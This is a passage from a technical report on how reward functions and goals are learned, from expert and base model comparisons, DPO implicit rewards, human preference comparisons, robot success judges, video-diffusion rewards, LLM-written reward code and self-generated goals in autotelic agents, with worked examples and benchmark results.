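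If the original recordings are unavailable, the two models can generate the training data. To get a reward for each step of a trajectory, Nuti and colleagues compute ρ by averaging a smaller network's outputs over the state–action pairs.

This method requires no simulator and no inner loop of reinforcement learning. In the maze experiments, training a reward network took about two hours on one graphics processor, after about 24 hours of training for each diffusion model.

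The loss averages over noisy data, while the projection in the theory weights all of space equally. The network therefore fits best where data are common and may be badly wrong elsewhere, as with the other learned rewards in this report.

### Two bell curves of equal width

Suppose robots in the base recordings end up at positions that follow N(0, 1), and the expert's follow N(3, 1). The relative reward is

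ρ(x) = x²/2 − (x − 3)²/2 = 3x − 4.5

This is a straight line with a slope of 3, so it gives the direction of the goal but no stopping point. Position 10 gets a reward of 25.5 and position 3 only 4.5, although the expert almost never goes near 10. The base model provides the stopping point, because adding ρ to its log probability gives a curve that peaks at exactly 3. Doubling the weight on ρ moves the peak to 6. An agent trained on ρ alone would keep moving right until something blocked it.

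The relative reward has a peak only if the expert's behaviour is more concentrated than the base model's. With an expert that follows N(3, 0.25), the peak is at 4, beyond the expert's average, because the reward is higher for positions that the base model rarely visits. If the base positions follow the much wider N(0, 100), the peak moves to 3.01. A user who wants to infer the goal from the reward therefore needs a base model that covers the space broadly.

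### The baseline is part of the goal

The mud example shows how much the result depends on the base model. The expert takes the route with no muddy steps 70 percent of the time, the route with one muddy step 20 percent of the time, and the route with two muddy steps 10 percent of the time. The table gives the relative reward of each route for three possible base models.

| Base model's choices (no mud / one / two muddy steps) | No mud | One muddy step | Two muddy steps |
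|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.74 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The reward reflects the expert's dislike of mud when the base model ignores mud, but the penalty shrinks if the base model already avoids mud somewhat. In the last row, the base model avoids mud even more than the expert does, so the reward favours mud. All three rewards correctly describe how the expert differs from the base model used, but only the first describes what most people would call the expert's goal. Similarly, if the people in the base recordings were also heading for the exit, the comparison would largely remove the exit from the goal.

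### Finding the goal in a maze

Nuti and colleagues first tested the method on Maze2D, in which a program steers a ball through a maze by accelerating it. For each of four mazes, they trained one base model on trips between random points and eight expert models on trips to a fixed goal. They then trained five reward networks for each of the 32 expert models. They located the peak of a learned reward by averaging the predicted rewards of all short stretches of movement through each cell.

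The peak fell within one grid cell of the true goal in 78 percent of the 160 cases. That margin is generous, since it could cover as many as nine of the 25 cells in the five-by-five maze. The success rate was about the same in the simpler and the more complicated mazes. It fell only to 75 percent in a smaller test of 24 cases with 10,000 recorded transitions each instead of 10 million. The broad base data probably helped, for the reason the bell curves illustrate.

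They also trained new agents from scratch on the extracted rewards. On average, these agents earned 74 percent as much true reward as agents trained directly on the true reward. The figure was 82 percent in the open maze but only 65 and 69 percent in the two largest mazes. A reward that peaks in roughly the right place is enough to train a useful agent, though a noticeably worse one than the true reward produces.

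### Steering weak planners

The second test used the simulated running robots from D4RL. The base models learned from poor running and the expert models from expert running. Nuti and colleagues steered the base models with the extracted reward and, for comparison, with a discriminator, a network of the same design trained to tell expert trajectories from base ones. They also used both methods to steer medium-quality models that had played no part in training the rewards or discriminators.

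| | Unsteered | Discriminator | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models, average | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |
| Weak Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Medium models, average | 71.44 | 75.65 | 78.78 |
| Medium HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |

The relative reward improved every model, but most of the weak models' gain came from Walker2d. The other two robots gained only one to two and a half points. On the medium HalfCheetah model, the plain discriminator scored slightly higher, though the difference is within the margin of error. In theory, perfect guidance would turn the weak models into the expert, which should score about 100. The actual scores were far lower, even with the guidance strength tuned for each robot.

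In theory, the discriminator contains the same information, because log(D / (1 − D)) for a perfect discriminator is the log ratio of expert to base. The difference may come from how the two networks learn. In the bell-curve example, D is 0.999999 at position 6. A discriminator that got the slope badly wrong there would still classify nearly everything correctly, so its training would hardly correct the error. The relative reward network is trained on the slope, which guidance uses.

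### Safe and unsafe images

Nuti and colleagues also compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant that steers images away from a set of undesirable prompts. They generated one image with each model for each of 4,703 prompts written to provoke unsafe images. The extracted reward separated the two sets of images with over 90 percent accuracy, although they had not trained it as a classifier.

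That figure measures how well the reward identifies which model made an image, not whether the image is harmful. The evidence on harm comes from examples, in which the highest-rated images were harmless and the lowest-rated typically contained violent, hateful or disturbing material. The goal came from the developers of Safe Stable Diffusion, who had described in words what to avoid. The reward network recovered the effect of that description from the images.

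### A learned goal energy

The negative of the relative reward is the kind of goal energy that guided planners such as DOG need. It assigns a single number to a whole trajectory, is differentiable, and can be added to other energies. Wang and colleagues suggested replacing hand-written functions with a neural network, and the relative reward could serve as that network without anyone writing a formula or labeling trajectories with rewards.

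The method still requires an expert model, so somebody must have recorded an agent already pursuing the goal. Anyone with such a model could run it directly, so the reward is useful mainly for transferring the goal to another model or combining it with other goals. The medium-quality robots are evidence for the first use, and weak models retrained from new random starting points also improved, from 28.4 to 33.5 on average. In each case, though, the robot's body and goal stayed the same. The user also has to choose the base model, and that choice determines which parts of the expert's behaviour count as the goal.

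### Implicit rewards in language models

The same comparison is easier with language models. They generate a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign each token a probability, so we can calculate the log ratio of two models' probabilities directly, without training a third network to match their scores.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made this ratio the basis of a widely used training method, **DPO**. Developers often tune a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under this objective has the familiar form of a base distribution times an exponential reward:

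π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Every tuned model therefore defines an **implicit reward**, the log ratio of its probabilities to those of the reference model. DPO adjusts the model until this reward matches people's choices between pairs of responses, without training a separate reward model.

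As in the mud example, the reward depends on the ratio of the probabilities after and before tuning, not on the final probability alone. Suppose tuning raises the probability of response A from 2 to 4 percent and lowers that of response B from 10 to 5 percent. B is still more likely, but A has the higher implicit reward. With β = 1, the model predicts that people prefer A 80 percent of the time.

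*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to extracting a relative reward, because it uses demonstrations instead of preferences. It tunes a pretrained model on good responses, then continues training by reinforcement learning, using the log ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the pretrained model's as the reward. In the bell-curve example, the model would start at 3 and keep moving away from 0. The method assumes that the demonstrations changed the model in a direction worth following further.

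Mistral-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 21.8 to 30.0 with ordinary tuning and to 32.4 with the extra stage. Going further in the same direction did not improve every result, however. With Llama 3, accuracy at following instructions rose from 28 to 41 percent, but accuracy on difficult science questions, answered with written reasoning, fell from 26 to 18 percent.

Implicit rewards also depend heavily on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a rating from the network's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both kinds to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree, and both learned to do so perfectly. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit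 ones were right about 2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Training had raised the probability of particular words, sometimes at the expense of other words with the same meaning.

That test was extreme, and results with ordinary chat data were more mixed. Implicit rewards were again less robust than explicit ones to paraphrase and translation, but they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues also ruled out one common explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Their models recognised a certain kind of route through a graph with 99 percent accuracy but could not produce any.

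### Rewards without a baseline

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that a single language model already contains a reward, with no reference model and no further training. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and makes the token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. This is the soft policy from the start of the report at a temperature of 1, with logits in place of Q-values. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the logits are the soft Q-function. They then subtract the value of the next state to get an **endogenous reward** for each token:

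r = Q(text so far, token) − V(text including the token)

Since log π = Q − V, we can rewrite this as

r = log π(token | text so far) + V(text so far) − V(text including the token)

If we add up the endogenous reward over a response without discounting, the values in the middle cancel, leaving the log probability of the response plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Ranking responses to a prompt by this total is therefore the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them. An agent that maximises this reward, with no bonus for randomness, would always give the model's most probable response.

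The most probable response is a good goal only if the training text came from people pursuing that goal well. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal training data among the proof's assumptions. Text from the internet rarely meets this standard. Rafailov and colleagues gave the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat half the time. If the misconception were slightly more common than the truth, maximising probability would make the model repeat it every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's biases.

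They also prove an advantage over imitation for responses of length H. If the model's log probability for each token is wrong by at most ε, the upper limit on the loss grows with Hε for a model trained on the endogenous reward and with H²ε for the original model. This applies only if the training text came from an expert who was optimal under the true reward. Repeating the process brings no further gain, because the new model is already the best one for its own reward.

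In Li and colleagues' first experiments, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better response 70.2 percent of the time on the benchmark RM-Bench. The best trained reward model they list scored 70.1 percent, and the same Qwen model scored 64.6 percent when prompted to judge the responses. The endogenous reward did much better than the trained models on chat and slightly worse than the best of them on mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised a mathematics-focused language model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. They did not compare this with training on another reward, so part of the gain may come from more consistent answers, since they mention that the original model sometimes drifted into nonsense partway through a solution.

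A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), gave a less favourable result. Li had also led the work on endogenous rewards. *RMGAP* tested whether reward models can identify which of several responses suits a particular request, such as one for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward | Correct choices between two responses |
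|---|---|
| Best trained reward model | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a verifier | 66.8% |
| Endogenous reward of the same Qwen model | 61.3% |
| Two models trained with DPO | 55.4% and 54.5% |

Here the Qwen model was better at judging responses when asked directly than through its endogenous reward, the reverse of the earlier result. Even so, *LC-ERD*, a May 2026 paper on training models to reason, builds on the same identity between logits and soft Q-values and treats the recovered reward as a measure of logical consistency. The identity alone doesn't establish that the reward measures consistency, because a model can assign a high probability to a common mistake.

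## Learning goals from human judgement, video and pretrained models

A goal function fitted to recorded behaviour is limited by the abilities of whoever produced the recordings, and for some tasks nobody can produce any. But people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot perform. For example, no person can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed learning the reward from people's judgements.

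Human judgements also cover behaviour that experts avoid, such as taking five muddy steps rather than six. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) object that most inverse reinforcement learning needs new expert demonstrations whenever the task changes. They start instead from a model trained on large amounts of text and images, which can already recognise a folded towel or an open drawer to some extent.

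### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues show a person two short clips and ask which is better, because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. To get a reward from the answers, they use the **Bradley-Terry model**, published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B. We can rewrite the right-hand side as 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two sums. Suppose the maze robot heads for the exit in clip A and bumps into a wall in clip B, and a reward network gives the clips totals of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person prefers A 73 percent of the time. A gap of zero gives 50 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

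The loss is the negative log of the probability the network gave the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large. If the person calls the clips equally good, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero.

This is the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations with only two trajectories to choose from. The constant Z then has two terms, so a computer can fit the reward like any other classifier, without the inner loop.

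People also make mistakes. If the network's predicted reward is 10 higher for A than for B, one careless answer for B gives a loss of about 10 and changes the learned reward a lot. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which reduces that loss to about 3.

### The 2017 experiments

Their system runs three processes at once. An agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who takes three to five seconds to compare them. It also keeps refitting the reward to all the comparisons so far. The system trains several reward networks and favours pairs on which they disagree, although on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

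Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward and hid it from the agent. They also kept episodes running after a robot fell over, because ending them would have revealed part of the goal. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 answers per game had mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

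The backflip had no known reward to compare with. The researchers answered 900 comparisons in under an hour, and the simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The method was also cheap, with 5,000 answers costing about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for an Atari game costing about $25.

However, the answers had to be collected throughout training. When they were all collected at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

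### Reward models in 2026

Chatbot developers fit the same loss to pairs of written responses. Their reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Reward models for robots now often start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, and many rate progress as well as success. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they rate progress because a signal at the end of a task doesn't show whether the robot is getting closer to the goal, making no progress or undoing earlier work.

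An expert's video is easy to label with progress, since frame t of T can simply get the value t/T. This treats every second of the video as equally useful, which is crude. A failed attempt is harder to label, because the robot may almost finish and then drop the object. Liang and colleagues use failed attempts anyway, by comparing them with other videos. Their model, Robometer, learns from over a million trajectories, covering 21 types of robot as well as human videos. It needs no new human judgements, because the computer builds the comparisons by three rules:

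- An expert's video is better than a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video that matches the instruction is better than a video of another task.
- An expert's video is better than a version with part of it played backwards.

Robometer predicts directly which of two videos is better, whereas the 2017 system derived this from the gap between two rewards. Robometer's comparisons therefore affect its progress estimates only through the network that both predictions share. Liang and colleagues tested how well the final progress estimates ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons still raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, which means that about 82 percent of pairs are in the right order if there are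 no ties. The best earlier model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50.

Robometer was also tested on a real robot arm, where at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with its reward raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. Each of these success rates comes from only 20 trials.

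### How often the models misjudge success

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test of such judges so far. It had 13 models decide whether robot arms had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures were not staged. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

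| Model | All sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian (built to detect robot failures) | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B (built to reward robots) | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The best model was therefore wrong about one time in four. The models did well when an object's movement showed whether the task had worked, but little better than guessing when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. Current systems may do better, since Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025 and the test included neither Robometer nor the strongest general models of late 2026.

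Training a model specifically to detect failures did not help across sources. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialists with the general model each started from, and all five did worse. Guardian scored 0.85 on one of the sources its developers had released, but 0.63 on average. The same pattern may explain why *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a much better result. Chen fine-tuned a judge on more than 52,000 recorded episodes, and it reached 95.2 percent balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes, all from one model of robot. This method may produce a reliable judge for a single type of robot, but we can infer little about other robots from the result.

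When the evidence was unclear, the models in FailBench tended to call an attempt a success, and more reasoning did not correct this. *OSCAR* (2026) reports the opposite bias in GPT-5, which watched 100 real robot clips and was told to count a task as done only if the robot had fully completed it. GPT-5 recognised 90 percent of the failures but only 66 percent of the successes. Its balanced accuracy, 0.78, is close to that of the best model in FailBench. The direction of the errors seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

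When a judge's verdict serves as a reward, it matters whether its errors are missed successes or rewarded failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. A judge like the one in *OSCAR* would reward about 13 of the successes and 8 of the 80 failures, so 38 percent of the rewards would be mistakes. A judge that is right 77 percent of the time on both successes and failures would reward about 15 successes and 18 failures, so more than half would be mistakes. Early in training, when most attempts fail, a judge that rarely mistakes a failure for a success is therefore more useful than one that catches every success.

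Small changes to a model's input can improve its judgements. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the part of the picture that would decide the outcome, then judge an enlarged crop of it. This raised its balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, but accuracy on contact-rich assembly stayed near chance. *D&A* (2026) changes only the prompt, so that the model describes complete success before it scores the video. Without this step, models tend to assume that the attempt succeeds and report progress that never happened. With it, an untrained judge matched or beat specially trained reward models.

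### Rewards from video models

Another group of methods trains a model on videos of experts and rewards the robot when its own camera images resemble them. In VIPER, a method from 2023, the reward is the log probability that the video model gave to the frame the robot actually produced. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found that this reward fell sharply on new expert videos, even though the behaviour in them was just as good. They use the model's uncertainty about the next frame instead:

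reward = average of log p(next frame | recent frames), over next frames drawn from the model

The reward is the negative of the **conditional entropy** of a video diffusion model's next frame, given the preceding images. After familiar, expert-like images, the model generates similar next frames each time, so the entropy is low and the reward is high. Its predictions vary more after unfamiliar images, which lowers the reward.

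Suppose a robot hand is reaching for a door handle, and the model assigns a 90 percent chance to the hand grasping the handle next and a 10 percent chance to it adjusting its position first. If an expert adjusts first, a reward based on log probability is −2.3, which heavily penalises a sensible move. The entropy-based reward is −0.33 for either move. If the hand had been waving about, the model might have assigned equal probability to four possible next frames, giving an entropy-based reward of −1.39.

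This reward indicates only whether the situation looks like one an expert would be in. Because the videos are unlabelled and come from several tasks, the reward doesn't specify which task the robot should do. Huang and colleagues therefore add the environment's success signal and a bonus for reaching new situations. On nine of their ten tasks, the bonus has a weight of 0.95 and the entropy-based reward only 0.05, though the weights don't show how much each contributes.

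Huang and colleagues tested seven tasks with a simulated gripper and three with a simulated hand, using 20 expert videos for each gripper task. Success rates were 38 percent higher than the best competing method's on the gripper tasks and 35 percent higher on the hand tasks, although every method also received the success signal. The same reward also helped on five tasks absent from the videos. Agents did worse when they removed the randomness from the denoising so that the same images always produced the same reward, apparently because the random variation had encouraged exploration.

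In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) generate a video of success for the robot to imitate. Their system, GenReward, gives a video diffusion model a starting image and a written task, and the model produces a short video of a robot doing the task. One part of the reward is the similarity between this video and the robot's recent images, which the video model's encoder first compresses. For the other part, a model that matches images to text picks the frame that best fits the task description, and another network estimates how likely the robot is to reach that frame from its current state if it takes a given action.

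GenReward adds both parts to the environment's reward, which in the main tests was already a detailed hand-written formula. The table gives the average return for three simulated tasks.

| Task | Environment's reward alone | GenReward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an object out of a hole | 193 | 582 |
| Pick an object from a bin | 398 | 822 |
| Place an object on a shelf | 154 | 814 |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the settings in the paper. The robot receives the similarity reward once every 128 steps, in episodes of 256 steps, with a weight of 0.01. Since the similarity can't exceed 1, it adds at most 0.02 to a return of several hundred. Yet the paper reports that agents did worse without it, so the printed settings may be incomplete.

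The content of the video mattered, but video with the wrong content still gave some of the benefit. On another task, agents scored 454 with the environment's reward alone, 796 with GenReward, and 574 with GenReward when objects in the generated video jumped impossibly from place to place. Comparisons between these methods need caution. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues' method never succeeded at opening a door with the simulated hand, but Huang and colleagues had presented the same task as one of their clearest successes. The two papers combined the method with different environment rewards.

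### Language models that write the reward

Some researchers have a language model write the reward function as code. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task. GPT-4 wrote a batch of candidate rewards, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4 then revised the best candidate using the training statistics, and the cycle repeated. On 83 percent of 29 tasks, the resulting reward worked better than one written by human experts. Its successor, *DrEureka* (2024), also has the language model choose how to vary the simulator's physics, so that the trained policy works on a real robot.

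Eureka searches for extra rewards that help an agent do well at a task, but a person still defines the goal by writing a measure of success for each task. The system uses that measure to choose among candidate rewards. The search saves engineers the kind of work that the Dota 2 developers did by hand.

Without such a measure, as when GPT-4 wrote goal energies for DOG, the goal is the language model's interpretation of a sentence. This could be called learned, because the model learned what "open the door" means from text that people wrote. But the finished code doesn't change with new evidence about what this user wants, whereas a reward fitted to comparisons changes with every answer. So with reward code, the goal is for the most part still written rather than learned, but by the language model instead of the engineer. One version of Eureka comes closer to learning a goal, because people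 watch the trained agent and describe what they would like changed, and GPT-4 rewrites the reward accordingly.

As Liang and colleagues point out, the main practical limit of reward code is that most of these methods need exact information about the scene, such as the position of every object. A simulator can supply this, but a robot with a camera often can't.

### Fitting a model to the goals people invent

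Programs can also describe goals that would be hard to specify as a target state. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Whether a throw counts depends on the whole sequence of events, because the block's final position doesn't show where the player stood.

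The researchers collected 98 usable games and translated each one by hand into a small programming language. Each program specifies what has to happen, in what order, and how many points it earns. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing to calculate the score, so each program is a goal function over trajectories.

Davidson and colleagues then fitted a second function, which rates the games themselves by how much they resemble games that people invent. It describes each game g by 89 features φ(g), such as the length of the program, whether its parts refer to one another, and whether players had ever managed to do what it requires. The rating is a weighted sum:

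f(g) = θ · φ(g)

To fit the weights θ, the researchers needed bad games as well as good ones. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each game by deleting a random part of the program and growing a random replacement, which gave 100,352 copies in total. The loss for a real game is

−log [exp(f(real)) / (exp(f(real)) + Σ exp(f(damaged)))]

When a real game is compared with only one damaged copy, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with the real game always as the preferred item. The researchers still supplied the features themselves. They looked at the damaged games that got high ratings and added features to detect what was wrong with them.

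To generate new games, a search algorithm starts with random game programs, changes them or combines parts of two, and keeps the highest-rated game in each of 2,000 categories. The categories are based on what a game involves, such as throwing balls or stacking blocks, and the human games fall into only 47 of them. Half of the 2,000 generated games were rated higher than the median human game, though this mainly shows that the search worked, since it selected for high ratings.

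In the better test, 100 new people rated games without knowing where they came from. GPT-4 had translated all the programs, including the human ones, back into plain English. In categories that also contained a human game, ratings of the generated games did not differ significantly from ratings of the human ones on any of seven questions, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. People found generated games from the other categories harder to understand, less fun and less human-like, even after the researchers had left out the ten with the lowest scores from the fitted function. Some of these games combined parts that made sense separately but didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

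The fitted function f also agreed with some of the human judgements. People found games with higher values of f easier to understand, more fun to play and more human-like, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues suggest that f is highest for the most typical games. An agent that used f to choose its own goals would therefore tend to pick sensible but ordinary ones.

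## Agents that generate or search for their own goals

The goal functions described so far all come from people, through a formula, a demonstration, a judgement or something they wrote. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have none of these. Some researchers therefore have the agent produce goals from its own experience, so that the set of goals can grow with its abilities. For example, once a robot can reach a door, it can practise opening it and then look for goals in the next room.

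*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls such agents **autotelic**, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". It defines a goal as a pair of a compact description, such as (5, 5), and a reward function that measures progress towards it. At a minimum, the agent chooses targets from a goal space that an engineer has fixed, such as the 25 cells of the maze. It can also learn the goal space, meaning which goals exist and how to describe them. The agent, or a search program around it, can learn the reward function too.

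### Sample, try, update

An autotelic agent repeats a simple loop:

1. It observes where it is and samples a goal.
2. It acts with a goal-conditioned policy and stores what happened.
3. It takes a batch of stored steps, relabels some of them with other goals, and computes its own rewards.
4. It updates the policy and, in the more advanced versions, the goal descriptions, the reward function and the rule for sampling goals.

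As in *Planning as Descent*, the relabelling lets a run that missed its goal count as a success for the place it reached.

Much of the research concerns how to sample goals, because an agent that ignores difficulty when sampling wastes time on goals that are trivial or impossible. Some methods favour goals that the agent has rarely reached. GoalGAN, a 2018 method, trains a generator to propose goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches only some of the time. However, a goal can also have an intermediate success rate because of luck. If a door opens at random half the time, an agent will reach the space behind it in about half of its attempts, however long it practises.

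Other methods therefore measure **learning progress**, the change in the success rate. One version that Colas and colleagues describe gives each group of goals the value

v = (1 − success rate) × |change in success rate|

Suppose the maze robot compares its recent attempts with earlier ones:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next cell | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The far corner | 20% | 40% | 0.12 |
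| A cell behind the random door | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A walled-off cell | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A cell it used to reach more often | 90% | 70% | 0.06 |

The robot would mostly practise the far corner. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the robot also returns to goals it has started to forget. But it has to estimate success rates from a limited number of attempts. If it makes 20 attempts at the random door in each period, chance alone will make the two rates differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. That gives the door a value of about 0.06, the same as the half-forgotten cell.

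### Learning the goal space

In most of the work that Colas and colleagues review, engineers define the goal space in advance. An agent that sees only camera images can learn a goal space by training a generative model on the images it has collected and sampling new images as goals. It also needs a measure of how close it is to a goal, and some agents learn to estimate the number of steps between two states. In a maze, this estimate is better than straight-line distance, which treats two cells on opposite sides of a wall as close even if the path between them is long.

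A model trained on past images proposes goals similar to what the agent has already seen, which limits exploration. An agent that uses language can get around this by recombining words. IMAGINE (Colas et al., 2020) invents goals by combining parts of sentences it met in training, which improved its exploration. It learns its reward function from language descriptions of what it did while exploring, so the descriptions determine which differences between outcomes count. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, extend the idea to text worlds. They hope the agent will create its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to hard ones until it has mastered every skill it can achieve, and they stress the importance of how it represents its goals.

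### Skill discovery

With **skill discovery**, an agent can learn its goals and their reward functions together. At the start of each attempt, the computer draws a skill number z at random. The number has no meaning at first. Training then looks for behaviour that makes z easy to guess from the states the agent visits, by maximising the mutual information between the skill Z and the state S:

I(Z, S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

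H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before we look at the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the maze robot has four skills and uses them equally often, so H(Z) is 2 bits. If each skill ends in a different corner, the final cell reveals the skill, so H(Z | S) is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits. If two skills end in one corner and two in another, the mutual information is 1 bit. If all four end in the same cell, it is zero.

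The agent can't compute H(Z | S) directly, so a discriminator learns to guess the skill from the state. Its guess supplies the reward, usually in the form

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p is the probability of drawing that skill, 0.25 in the example. A state where q is 0.97 gives a reward of 1.36, and a state that reveals nothing about the skill gives zero. GAIL also uses a discriminator as a reward, but its learner has to resemble an expert, while these skills only have to differ from one another.

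That requirement doesn't force the skills to be far apart or useful. Four skills that end in four neighbouring cells also carry 2 bits, as long as the discriminator can tell the cells apart. The skills the robot learns also depend on the discriminator's input. If an engineer gives it only the x coordinate, the robot gets no reward for learning separate skills for moving up and moving down.

### LEXA

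LEXA, which Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues introduced in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), uses one policy to find goals and another to reach them. It first uses camera images to learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The policy that finds goals, called the explorer, trains on these predicted results. It earns reward for reaching situations where several predictors' outputs differ, which suggests that the robot has little experience there.

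The robot then carries out the explorer's behaviour, and the images it collects become goals for the second policy, the achiever. The achiever also practises inside the world model. It is rewarded for getting close to the goal image, measured either by the distance between the model's internal codes or by a learned estimate of the number of steps needed to reach it. After training, a user can show the robot a new image, and the achiever tries to reproduce the scene without further practice.

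Disagreement between predictors is a better signal than surprise in the case of the random door. A single predictor would keep making errors about the door, but with enough data, the predictions of several would converge on a 50% chance that it opens. The explorer would then stop seeking it out. LEXA learns what the robot can do, but the user still sets the robot's goal by supplying an image.

### A diffusion model that proposes goals

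DiCuRL, which Sayar, Iacca and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion-based Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses a diffusion model to propose easier goals on the way to a distant target. The model takes the agent's state and turns random noise into a goal in ten denoising steps. Its loss has three parts:

loss = denoising loss − 10 × Q(s, g) − r(g, target)

The denoising loss keeps the proposals close to places the agent has visited. The Q-function favours goals that the agent can already reach, and the reward r favours goals near the final target. DiCuRL applies these terms during training, by sending gradients back through all ten steps, whereas DOG adds its goal energy while it denoises a plan.

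DiCuRL also learns the reward r. A network f assigns a number to each position. Training raises f at the target, lowers it at visited positions, and penalises any change of more than 1 in a single step. If this works perfectly, f falls by exactly 1 with each step away from the target, so a position eight steps away gets a reward of −8, even if it is only that far because the agent has to walk around a wall.

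Sayar and colleagues compared DiCuRL with nine other methods that choose intermediate goals. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent always succeeded, for DiCuRL and two competitors.

| Maze | DiCuRL | OUTPACE | HGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 28,333 | 29,800 | 48,750 |
| N-shaped | 108,428 | 113,333 | Not within a million |
| Spiral | 305,833 | 396,875 | Not within a million |

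HGG relies on straight-line distance, which probably explains its trouble with the harder mazes. OUTPACE uses the same learned reward as DiCuRL but picks its goals with a classifier instead of a diffusion model. On the first two mazes, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs. DiCuRL was faster on average on the spiral maze, but each average covers only five runs, and OUTPACE's results there varied by more than the gap between the methods.

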